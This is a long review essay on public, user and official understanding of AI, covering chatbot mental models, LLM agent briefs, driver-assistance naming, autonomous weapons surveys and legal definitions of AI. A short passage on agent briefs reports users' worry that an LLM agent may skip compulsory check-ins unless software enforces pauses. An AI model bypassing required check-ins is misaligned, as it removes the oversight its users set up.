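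The difference between the chatbots may have come from Google's reputation or from the task. Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself, while ChatGPT sent people to Expedia's site to finish it. Six participants thought ChatGPT needed no privacy notice because it had not asked them for sensitive information. Both companies had changed how their chatbots handled such requests by the time the paper came out, so repeating the experiment might give different numbers.

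### Where the answers come from

In March 2023, Capra and Arguello gave ten university students a web page with a Bing search box on the left and a chat based on GPT-3.5 on the right (*How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, 2023). When a student typed a search, the page also sent the query to the chat, but the chat never received the search results. Several students nevertheless thought the chat was summarising the results. One compared it to the short answers Google displays in response to questions.

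Given the layout, this was a reasonable guess, but it could mislead. A student who had read the listed pages and found them reliable might assume that the chat's answer was reliable too. But most of the students were wary and wanted to check what the chat told them.

One student was wary of chatbots because Siri and Alexa often gave irrelevant answers. The student was applying expectations from one kind of AI to another. Voice assistants of that time mostly matched spoken requests to a limited set of functions, so the comparison was technically poor, but it made the student more careful.

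Distrust did not always stop people from using a chatbot's answers. One student who said they did not trust the chatbot began copying its answers straight into their notes as the 20 minutes ran out. Interviews are better for learning what people believe than for learning whether they act on those beliefs under time pressure.

Capra and Arguello describe their results as preliminary, and one of them did all the analysis in less than a week. The products have also changed since then, and the students' mistaken explanation would now fairly describe a chatbot with web search.

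Technical training makes the lookup theory less common but doesn't eliminate it. For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students in autumn 2025 why LLMs hallucinate, and 52 answered. Many described word prediction, but others described a search, including one who wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data".

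Each explanation of chatbot errors suggests a different remedy. Someone who thinks a chatbot invents an answer when its database has none will expect a fuller database to solve the problem, while someone who blames badly written prompts will try to write better ones. Students who said that the model picks likely words, or does not understand what it writes, had more reason to expect errors to continue regardless of the data or the prompt.

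Shoufan and Esmaeil suggest that the search-engine model may be why so many students blamed gaps in the training data. That inference is weak, because a system that predicts from patterns also has less information to use where its training text is sparse. The researchers also counted comments rather than students, and the students answered online, where they could look things up. One student mentioned doing "some research" first.

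Some students based a test on their explanation of the chatbot. They asked it the same question again, and if the answer changed, they concluded that it was guessing. This catches some errors, but a model can give the same false answer every time.

There is some evidence that the accuracy of people's mental models affects how well they interact with such systems. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that users of an information-seeking dialogue system had conflicting models of it, and that those with more valid models had more successful conversations. Changing the system's behaviour to fit what users already believed also improved results. For everyday use, a designer can therefore sometimes adapt the system instead of educating the user, but this does not help people decide how to vote on AI regulation.

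### When a reply makes no sense

The interview study most relevant to arguments about AI risk is *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025), in which 20 people used ChatGPT 3.5 and experienced "nonsensical hallucinations", meaning unpredictable replies that made no sense to them. Participants who had studied computer science or used LLMs a lot took these replies for errors, while novices thought the chatbot was acting on its own.

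Nonsense from ChatGPT could change a person's whole idea of it. It had seemed polite and soothing, but then seemed either an "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced users went back to thinking of ChatGPT as a machine and continued, while the novices' interpretation led to a general fear of AI.

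Gibberish is poor evidence of an independent will, since an unlucky random draw of tokens can produce it. Calling it an error doesn't explain much either, and an experienced user who does so may know only that such things happen and mean nothing. Because Rapp and colleagues put computer scientists and frequent users in the same group, their comparison can't show whether training or familiarity made the difference. Newer chatbots seldom produce this sort of nonsense, so novices today may have other reasons to be frightened.

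In a larger survey, *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) questioned 220 British and American users who had received what the researchers called deceptive responses from ChatGPT. About half held the designers responsible for these responses, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10% blamed users.

The 21% did not necessarily believe that ChatGPT meant to deceive them, since people also say that faulty brakes were responsible for a crash without thinking the brakes intended it. The most common complaints were about oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%), neither of which suggests intent to deceive. In follow-up interviews with 12 of the respondents, many said they became more cautious after a false answer, but their trust could recover when they saw advantages in using ChatGPT.

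### What users think an LLM agent is

People who delegate long tasks to LLM agents have a different worry, that the agent will deviate from what they asked for. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two briefs for the same long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. The brief for the colleague gave the goal and left the route open, like a compass, while the brief for the AI gave detailed instructions meant to prevent any deviation, more like railway tracks.

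The participants said they expected an agent to follow the letter of an instruction but miss its purpose, and to "steamroll right ahead", as one put it, where a person would stop and ask. So they broke the work into steps and added compulsory check-ins and "tripwires", points at which the agent had to pause. One participant, who was exploring a new product, gave the AI everything in the human's brief and also required a report at least daily on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next.

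Participants also thought an agent had vast general knowledge but might misapply it to their project, so they included selected background material in their briefs. They saw little need to save an agent's time, and some planned to have several agents compete on the same task, which would waste a lot of time if done with human colleagues.

These users feared an agent with too little judgement, whereas the novices in Rapp and colleagues' study feared a chatbot with a will of its own. The two fears call for different precautions, because clearer instructions should help with an agent that does exactly what it is told, but there is less reason to expect an agent with its own aims to obey them.

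The railway-track brief treats an LLM agent much like a classical autonomous system. One participant wanted the instructions to be more "executable", as if they were a program. The comparison is partly right, since developers train these models to follow instructions, but an LLM agent may still skip a check-in that the brief makes compulsory unless separate software enforces the pause. The participants seem to have partly expected this, since they also regarded current AI as unreliable.

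Petridis and colleagues studied only the writing of the briefs and didn't give them to an agent, so the study can't show whether the tracks would have worked. Sanchez and colleagues warn that agents may make mental models harder to form and study, because these systems adapt and act across files, applications and websites.

The samples are also unusual. Petridis and colleagues chose early adopters, and another study of an agentic chatbot, described in the blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), recruited 24 people from a large technology company. Neither sample shows how people who have never used an agent imagine one, though they may well have opinions about whether agents are safe.

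## How people understand self-driving cars, drones and autonomous weapons

Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons often combine hand-written rules, trained image recognition and some human supervision. Researchers can study what drivers do with their hands and eyes as well as what they believe. But most studies of these cars and weapons cover how much the machine can do without a person, and few cover how it works.

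### Who watches the road and who picks the target

The car industry grades automation from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere by itself. Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise are Level 2 systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, explains in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that these systems steer and control the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. A driverless taxi is Level 4, so it does all the driving, but only in certain places or conditions. If a truck pulls across the road and the cameras miss it, the driver of a Level 2 car must brake, but a driverless taxi has no driver to do so.

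The levels of driving automation describe who is responsible for the driving, not how the car works. Cars at different levels may all use a neural network to recognise trucks and a feedback controller, as in cruise control, to hold their speed. A Level 2 car still needs a driver, however large its neural network is. Someone who understands the technology well can therefore still be dangerously wrong about what the car will do.

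The word "drone" causes similar confusion. Many armed drones have a remote operator who steers them and decides when to fire, so they are not autonomous weapons. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) described autonomous weapons to survey respondents as systems that can target and fire with no human input after activation. A weapon can fit that description without using machine learning. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches for incoming missiles by radar and, in its automatic mode, fires at objects whose speed and course meet set criteria. It has more in common with MiR's warehouse robot than with a chatbot. Other weapons may use trained image recognition to find a tank.

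Some military software only gives advice. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, for example, uses computer vision to help commanders identify targets (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). As with a Level 2 car, a person is responsible for noticing when it is wrong.

### What product names lead drivers to expect

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) analysed a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers to find out what a system's name alone suggests. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, picked at random, and gave the name of each system but not the make of car or any description.

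IIHS reports that 48% of the people asked about the name Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and Traffic Jam Assist). Six percent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be chance. But the name may not explain the whole gap, since some respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot and were recalling its reputation. The question about hands is also an imperfect test of understanding. Super Cruise was designed for hands-free driving, with a camera to check that the driver was looking at the road, yet at least two-thirds of the people who heard its name did not think this was safe.

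Polls that do not compare names are harder to interpret. In a poll by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 40% of 1,003 drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. Automotive Fleet reports that in another AAA poll, 22% expected such systems to do this "without any supervision". That phrase may account for much of the difference, because a Level 2 car does, in a sense, drive itself while someone supervises.

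A quiz by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the market research firm J.D. Power had the same weakness. Streetsblog's *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021) reports that most of the 4,000 car owners who took it thought driver assistance made a car "fully automated". Only 37% understood what an autonomous car can and can't do, and people who claimed to know a great deal did worse. In reply, Streetsblog's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) argued that the terminology was more to blame than the drivers. A driver who calls a car "self-driving" might well still keep both hands on the wheel.

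The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) reports an experiment in which 90 participants drove the same car after a short training session. Half were told that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and had an upbeat session about what it could do, while the other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limits and their own responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident in the system. Many of the differences between the groups persisted after the drive, and some grew.

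The researchers changed the name and the training together, so the effect of the name alone is unknown. The experiment shows that a drive does not always correct a first impression. Similarly, several days of using Kulesza and colleagues' music recommender did not, on average, teach people how it worked.

### What regular users believe and do

Despite Autopilot's name, its users were less likely than Super Cruise users to treat their cars as self-driving, which suggests that names are not the main influence on experienced drivers. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 Americans in 2021 and asked whether they had ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without their supervision. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they had, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12%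 of ProPILOT Assist users.

Design and advertising probably matter as well as names. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) notes that television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. Users of the three systems also reported different habits:

| Share who do this at least sometimes | Super Cruise on / off | Autopilot on / off | ProPILOT Assist on / off |
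|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a phone | 49% / 14% | 44% / 18% | 19% / 10% |
| Look away from the road for more than a few seconds | 54% / 12% | 44% / 19% | 22% / 10% |
| Read a book, magazine or newspaper | 3% / 3% | 18% / 5% | 6% / 4% |

Six percent of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system off, so a few people probably answered carelessly or as a joke. Two-thirds of the Autopilot group answered online, while nine in ten of the Super Cruise group answered by telephone, where people may be more reluctant to admit to reading at the wheel. The Autopilot group was also younger. Because of these differences, the cars alone may not explain the gaps between the groups.

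Drivers' habits may suit their cars better than their explanations of how the cars work. For IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), researchers showed 1,260 owners a video of a driver gently steering from one side of the lane to the other. Steering support stays on during this manoeuvre in Ford's and Nissan's systems but stops in Tesla's and General Motors'. Most owners of each system thought theirs stayed on.

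Yet the owners differed in what they said they would do when passing a truck and trailer that were touching the lane line. Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would pass without touching the wheel, and 48% less likely if the truck had been weaving. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that Tesla and General Motors drivers may avoid steering because switching the system back on is a nuisance. They could have learned this habit without forming a correct explanation. But more cautious people may also have chosen to buy Fords and Nissans.

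*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which still requires a driver's supervision. Many said they became comfortable with the system through repeated use. One recalled driving "maybe a mile" of a 600-mile trip by hand, and another felt nervous when returning to manual driving. Hundreds of uneventful miles are good evidence of how the car handles ordinary roads, but poor evidence about the rare moment when it fails and the driver has to act.

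### Regulators and courts on Tesla's names

In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that need a driver. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also quotes Tesla's website on trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the department instead gave the company 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot".

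Tesla avoided a suspension by dropping the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026) reports that Tesla also asked a Los Angeles court to set aside the DMV's false advertising decision, calling it "deeply flawed".

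European officials objected to the remaining name, "Full Self-Driving". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Dutch regulators, when they approved the system in April 2026, said a car with it "is not self-driving". On October 6 Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, and by October 9 Tesla was selling the package in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", though its American website kept the old name. Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) found that little else on the German website had changed. The site still said the car would drive people "almost anywhere" under their supervision, and it ended with a section titled "The future is autonomous". If names matter less than the rest of the marketing, this change may not alter what German drivers expect.

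Buyers have had less success in court. In October 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Tesla owners could not sue as a class over claims that their cars could fully drive themselves. The reason was a lack of proof that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Later that month a Seoul court rejected refund claims from 88 owners because the package had never promised driving without human involvement, Colliander (2026) reports in *Domstol*. The Seoul and California decisions can both be right, because a contract may promise only assistance while the product's name leads many people to expect more.

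### Support for autonomous weapons depends on the situation

Few people will ever operate an autonomous weapon, so researchers mostly ask whether people support having them. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports two survey experiments that varied the situation described to respondents. Earlier polls, which described no situation, had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz's respondents were significantly more supportive of developing them if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

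Some campaigners say that public opposition makes autonomous weapons unlawful under the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to the public conscience. This claim has weaker support if opposition falls when the enemy has the same weapon, as it did in these results.

The results also make it harder to blame opposition on a mistaken mental model. People can change their answer because the stakes have changed, while still picturing the same machine. The situation may also change what they picture. A weapon that protects troops may bring to mind a defensive gun, while "autonomous weapon" on its own may suggest a robot soldier. Horowitz measured support, not what people pictured, so his experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

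Other surveys found the same pattern. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 2018 Brookings survey in which 30% of people supported developing AI for warfare, and 45% supported it if adversaries were doing so. In their own 2020 survey, average support for autonomous weapons was 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but 2.31 for using them on a mission highly important to national security. They suggest that films such as *The Terminator* help explain the generally low support, though they did not test this.

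### Familiarity with AI and support for autonomous machines

Horowitz and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving vehicles, surgery by machines, automated cyber defence and autonomous weapons. In 2020 they also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People earned one point for using AI at home, one for using it at work, one for using it to choose music or films, and one for each of two knowledge questions they answered correctly. The average score was 1.26.

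| Application | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 | Difference in support per point of familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 | +0.09 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | +0.10 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 | +0.06 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | None detectable |

Support for AI was linked mainly to using it. Answering the two knowledge questions correctly did not predict greater support for any of the four applications, and it predicted less support for weapons. After adjustment for age, education, party and other differences, people who answered both correctly scored about 0.3 points lower on support for weapons than people who answered neither correctly. This is one notable result among several tests, and it can't show that knowledge caused the opposition.

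The knowledge questions were also a poor measure of how people picture these machines. One asked which of four techniques, among them "principal component analysis" and "decision tree", was not an example of supervised learning. Someone could get this wrong and still know that a self-driving car uses cameras to find the lane. Respondents also read that the surgical systems were "trained by an algorithm", but nothing about how the weapons worked, so a supporter of autonomous weapons might have been picturing either a learning machine or a radar-guided gun.

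More than 60% of people who had used a ride-sharing app such as Uber supported self-driving vehicles, compared with 42% of those who had not. The association remained after adjustment for age, education and familiarity with AI. Horowitz and colleagues attribute it to these users having already handed the driving to someone else. If they are right, these users' opinion of driverless cars depends partly on what they think of being a passenger, and correcting their ideas about AI might not change it.

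### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues studied how people use military advice from AI. In May 2025 they gave an aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the 2022 group was 25 or under and had some university education.

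Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser had been extensively tested. They tested for automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion, which means rejecting its advice when it is right. As an example of aversion, they cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

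In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% when they counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Among the young members of the public, how well the adviser had been tested made almost no difference.

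The two groups had nearly identical rates of algorithm aversion, about 45%, but this figure probably includes cases that weren't aversion. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A person who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as averse. The finding on automation bias is more reliable. Only a person whose first answer is right can be misled, and the cadets, who did better in practice, probably had more chances to make that mistake.

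It is less clear that understanding AI protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues measured AI knowledge with two multiple-choice questions. In one, respondents identified correct statements about AI, such as that machine learning is a type of AI. In the other, they identified the types of AI, and the expected answer was "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning". Those are types of machine learning, so the expected answer excludes a weapon that follows written rules. Of the cadets, 14% got both right, compared with 0.28% of the 9,000 adults in the original public survey.

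The researchers combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. To measure experience, they asked people whether they had used various technologies, including chatbots, self-driving cars, robots and search engines, and whether they thought these used AI. In the statistical model, this index did not predict who would follow wrong advice, but being a West Point cadet did. Military training, motivation or skill at the task could each explain that. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, little better than chance, so members of the public had good reason to take advice.

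The cadets' opinions were also more specific than a general trust or distrust of AI. They were more likely than the public to call AI dangerous but less likely to call it sinister, and on balance they disagreed that it was more accurate than humans. They seem to have worried about errors, not about a machine with bad intentions.

### Whether beliefs about chatbots carry over

Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a court case might expect an autonomous weapon to invent a target. That would be roughly right for a weapon with trained image recognition, which can label a bus as a tank. A gun that selects targets by radar criteria can also hit the wrong aircraft, but this happens because the aircraft met the criteria, so better training data would not help. Conversely, a person used to machines that follow fixed rules might expect a chatbot to obey every instruction.

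None of these studies tested whether such beliefs carry over from one kind of AI to another. Horowitz and colleagues found that people who used AI to choose music or films were more supportive of self-driving vehicles, but people who like new technology would probably favour both. Their surveys also predate ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues asked about chatbots and self-driving cars but combined the answers into a single index, which hides any influence of views about one on views about the other.

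People's beliefs about other AI systems could carry over to driverless cars, because most people know these cars only second-hand. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, few American adults had ridden in one, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable doing so. About half of American adults use chatbots, and that experience may influence what they expect of a driverless car. Films, news of crashes or a neighbour's Tesla may also influence their expectations.

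Researchers could separate these influences by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot that either answers correctly or makes an obvious mistake. They could then ask participants to predict what a driverless taxi will do when a truck pulls out, and what an automatic gun will do when an airliner approaches. If the chatbot's mistake changed those predictions, beliefs about the chatbot would have carried over to the other machines. To test the reverse, researchers could show other participants a video of a driverless car braking too late and then ask them about a chatbot.

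## What lawmakers and officials mean by AI

Anyone who drafts a law on AI has to decide which systems it covers. Drafters who picture a humanoid robot may overlook software that the local police already use. If they define AI as any program that makes a decision, the law may cover spreadsheets. Policy documents, statutes and surveys of officials give some evidence of whether the people who write rules confuse different kinds of AI, as members of the public sometimes do.

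### Comparing AI with humans

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared the definitions that researchers favour with those in policy documents. It used four types of definition from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The types differ in whether they measure a machine against humans or against an ideal of correctness, and in whether they concern how the machine thinks or how it behaves.

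| | Behaviour | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Does tasks that need intelligence when people do them | Imitates the way people think |
| Ideal | Acts effectively to achieve set goals | Reasons correctly from rules or data |

In 2019 the researchers ran two surveys, recruiting mainly through AI mailing lists. In the first, 98 AI researchers rated whether six technologies were based on AI. The share who agreed was 93% for Apple's assistant Siri, 80% for automated licence plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photos, 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum, 11% for a heat-sensing camera and 0% for binoculars. Eighteen people also wrote their own definition of AI, and 72% of these definitions fit the ideal types. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose between four definitions, one of each type, and 65% preferred one of the two ideal ones.

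Krafft and colleagues examined 40 English-language policy documents from an inventory kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Three coders independently classified each definition of AI by its main emphasis, and at least two agreed on all but two definitions. Of the definitions, 57% compared AI with humans. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

These percentages make the difference between the two groups look more certain than it is. Only 25 documents contained a definition, so 57% is about 14 of them. Even if both groups had been random samples, the 22-point gap between the documents and the second survey would be barely distinguishable from chance. Companies and campaign groups wrote some of the documents, so the results may not describe lawmakers. The ready-made definition of ideal behaviour offered to researchers came from the European Commission.

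As a check, Krafft and colleagues searched the definitions for the word "human" and found it in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' definitions. But a definition can use the word without comparing machines to people. For example, the 2019 OECD definition that the paper recommends to policymakers would be counted because it refers to "human-defined objectives".

Krafft and colleagues argue that definitions based on human likeness fit hypothetical future machines best, so policymakers who use such definitions may worry about those machines and neglect systems already in use. Earlier research in Seattle gives this some support. Government employees there did not count licence plate readers or booking-photo software as AI, although most of the researchers did. If a new law required those employees to list their department's AI systems, they might leave both out.

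However, the study did not test whether documents with human-like definitions paid less attention to existing systems. Human likeness is also less closely associated with future technology than it was in 2020, because chatbots that converse much like people are now in common use. A definition based on human likeness may draw attention to chatbots and away from less conspicuous software, such as a program that sorts job applications.

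A definition based on ideal behaviour is also compatible with concern about the future. In the first survey, 83% of researchers considered discrimination a relevant issue for AI, 82% economic inequality and 42% threats to human existence. Krafft and colleagues associate existential threats with human-like AI. But Russell, whose textbook favours the ideal of rational action, has warned about machines that pursue the wrong goal very effectively, which need not resemble people.

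### Two broad definitions and a narrow one

Official definitions have since moved towards the types that researchers preferred. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the system's objectives can be explicit or implicit. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same wording, and neither definition requires a system to resemble a human.

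The difficult word in these definitions is "infers". A thermostat is a machine that has an objective and changes its surroundings without an operator, so it is excluded only if switching on the furnace when the room is too cold does not count as inferring.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain which systems count as AI under the EU's AI Act. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. To qualify, a system must use techniques such as machine learning, or reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. The Commission's examples include a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning, language models that learn to predict the next token, and early medical programs that drew conclusions from doctors' knowledge.

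The Commission excludes standard spreadsheets, database filters and programs that forecast by taking an average. It also excludes chess programs that use minimax, which searches possible moves assuming the opponent will always make the best reply. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied largely on this kind of search, so it might not qualify as AI.

This boundary is hard to apply. The European Commission's guidelines count an early medical expert system as AI but not a minimax chess program, although both depend on rules that people wrote. Elsewhere the Commission refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from those that qualify. Some simple predictors that technically use machine learning are also excluded, because a basic statistical rule could do the same job. The guidelines are not binding, and the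 Commission plans to update them as new cases arise.

California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, covers a much narrower class. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), first defines an "artificial intelligence model" broadly, in terms similar to the OECD's. It then narrows this to a "foundation model", which has broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

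A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to pretrain an LLM as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 1 trillion weights and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough to make it a frontier model. With 200 billion weights and the same text, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and N then counts only that part.)

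Four familiar systems show how the definitions differ.

| System | OECD definition | EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet rule that marks invoices overdue after 30 days | Probably not AI, depending on what "infers" means | Not AI | Not covered |
| Thermostat with an on-off rule | Probably not AI, for the same reason | Almost certainly not AI | Not covered |
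| Program that learned one game by RL | AI | AI | Not covered, however much computation it used |
| Chatbot built on an LLM | AI | AI | Covered only if training its model took more than 10²⁶ operations |

The Commission mentions spreadsheets but not thermostats, so the EU answer for the thermostat is inferred from how the guidelines treat rules written by people. A thermostat that used machine learning to work out when a family would be home would probably count as AI, but one that predicted tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's temperatures probably would not.

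The AI Act excludes much of classical autonomy from its definition of AI, but puts game-playing programs and chatbots in one category. Its drafters did not necessarily confuse the two. To borrow Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, a law on vehicles can sensibly require working brakes on both bicycles and trucks.

Under the AI Act, duties depend largely on what a system is for. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements, and a program that plays chess for entertainment would normally be one of them. Software that screens job applicants faces stricter rules, although amendments in 2026 delayed these. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that the Parliament keeps up to date, gives December 2027 as the start date for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for the rest.

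A machine can also be dangerous without being AI in this sense. The stopping rule in MiR's warehouse robot, for example, would probably fall outside the definition, but a robot that fails to stop can injure someone, and other product safety laws still apply to it.

### Which definitions last longer

Lawmakers often prefer broad definitions because technology changes faster than statutes. The AI Act's preamble calls for "the flexibility to accommodate the rapid technological developments in this field". A 2019 law that listed only the systems then in use, such as licence plate readers and booking-photo software, would have missed chatbots. Krafft and colleagues agree that a definition should include future applications as well as current ones.

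Even broad definitions have needed revision. The 2019 OECD definition covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". A chatbot's reply arguably counted as a series of predictions, but the current version removes the doubt by adding "content" to the list. It also drops the phrase "human-defined objectives", which Krafft and colleagues had praised for making clear that people set AI's goals.

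A definition can also bring a new technology under a law that has no suitable rules for it. The AI Act's broad definition covered chatbots, but legislators still had to write rules for the models inside them. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by level of risk. A law based on intended use does not easily fit a model that can write a poem, screen job applicants or control a robot. According to the Parliament's guide, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, including LLMs.

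California's definition could become outdated sooner. It depends on how much computation a developer used, so better training methods might produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend any changes. But the department cannot make those changes itself, and legislators removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

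In return, the narrow definition gives developers more certainty. A company can estimate before training whether its model will exceed 10²⁶ operations, whereas the Commission says no automatic test can determine what counts as an AI system. A narrow definition also suits duties that make sense for only one kind of machine. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, which could not apply to a thermostat with an on-off rule because it has no model weights.

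### What officials know about AI

Specialists help draft laws, so a careful definition of AI does not show that the legislators who voted for it understand the technology. Surveys could measure officials' understanding more directly, but they have mostly measured opinions.

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support increased from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

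Support for regulation may have grown because "AI" had come to mean something different to these officials. Someone who thought of factory robots in 2022 might have thought of ChatGPT a year later and seen more need for regulation. That shift would probably also have changed their expectations about AI's effects, but Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in expectations about particular effects, such as surveillance or job losses. Officials did become more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. News coverage and political debate could also have increased support for regulation without changing what officials pictured.

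Support for specific policies did not change detectably either. However, each official saw only five of the 15 policies, which left about 170 answers per policy in each year, so the surveys could have missed even a shift of ten percentage points. They also used different samples, so they cannot show whether any individual official changed their mind.

More than half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they did. These answers measure confidence, which can be a poor guide to knowledge, as it was in the J.D. Power quiz on driver assistance. Most (57%) also thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to study it.

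Recent research on state legislators has focused on the politics of AI and legislators' own use of it. *How new issues become polarized*, accepted for publication in September 2025, examines how AI policy becomes a partisan issue, using a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. In March 2026, 40 Ohio legislators answered six questions about AI use and policy in an anonymous poll. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most used AI in their work and believed it made them more efficient, but that confusion persisted over how to regulate it and who should do so.

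Using AI at work is weak evidence of understanding it, as the Searchlight poll's results for regular users suggest. Uncertainty about regulation is also weak evidence of ignorance about AI, since a legislator may understand LLMs well and still be unsure whether Ohio or Congress should regulate them.

The Seattle research comes closer to showing a mistake about AI, but it examined what employees called AI, not how they thought it worked. An employee might know how a licence plate reader finds the letters in a photograph and still think of it as a camera rather than as AI.

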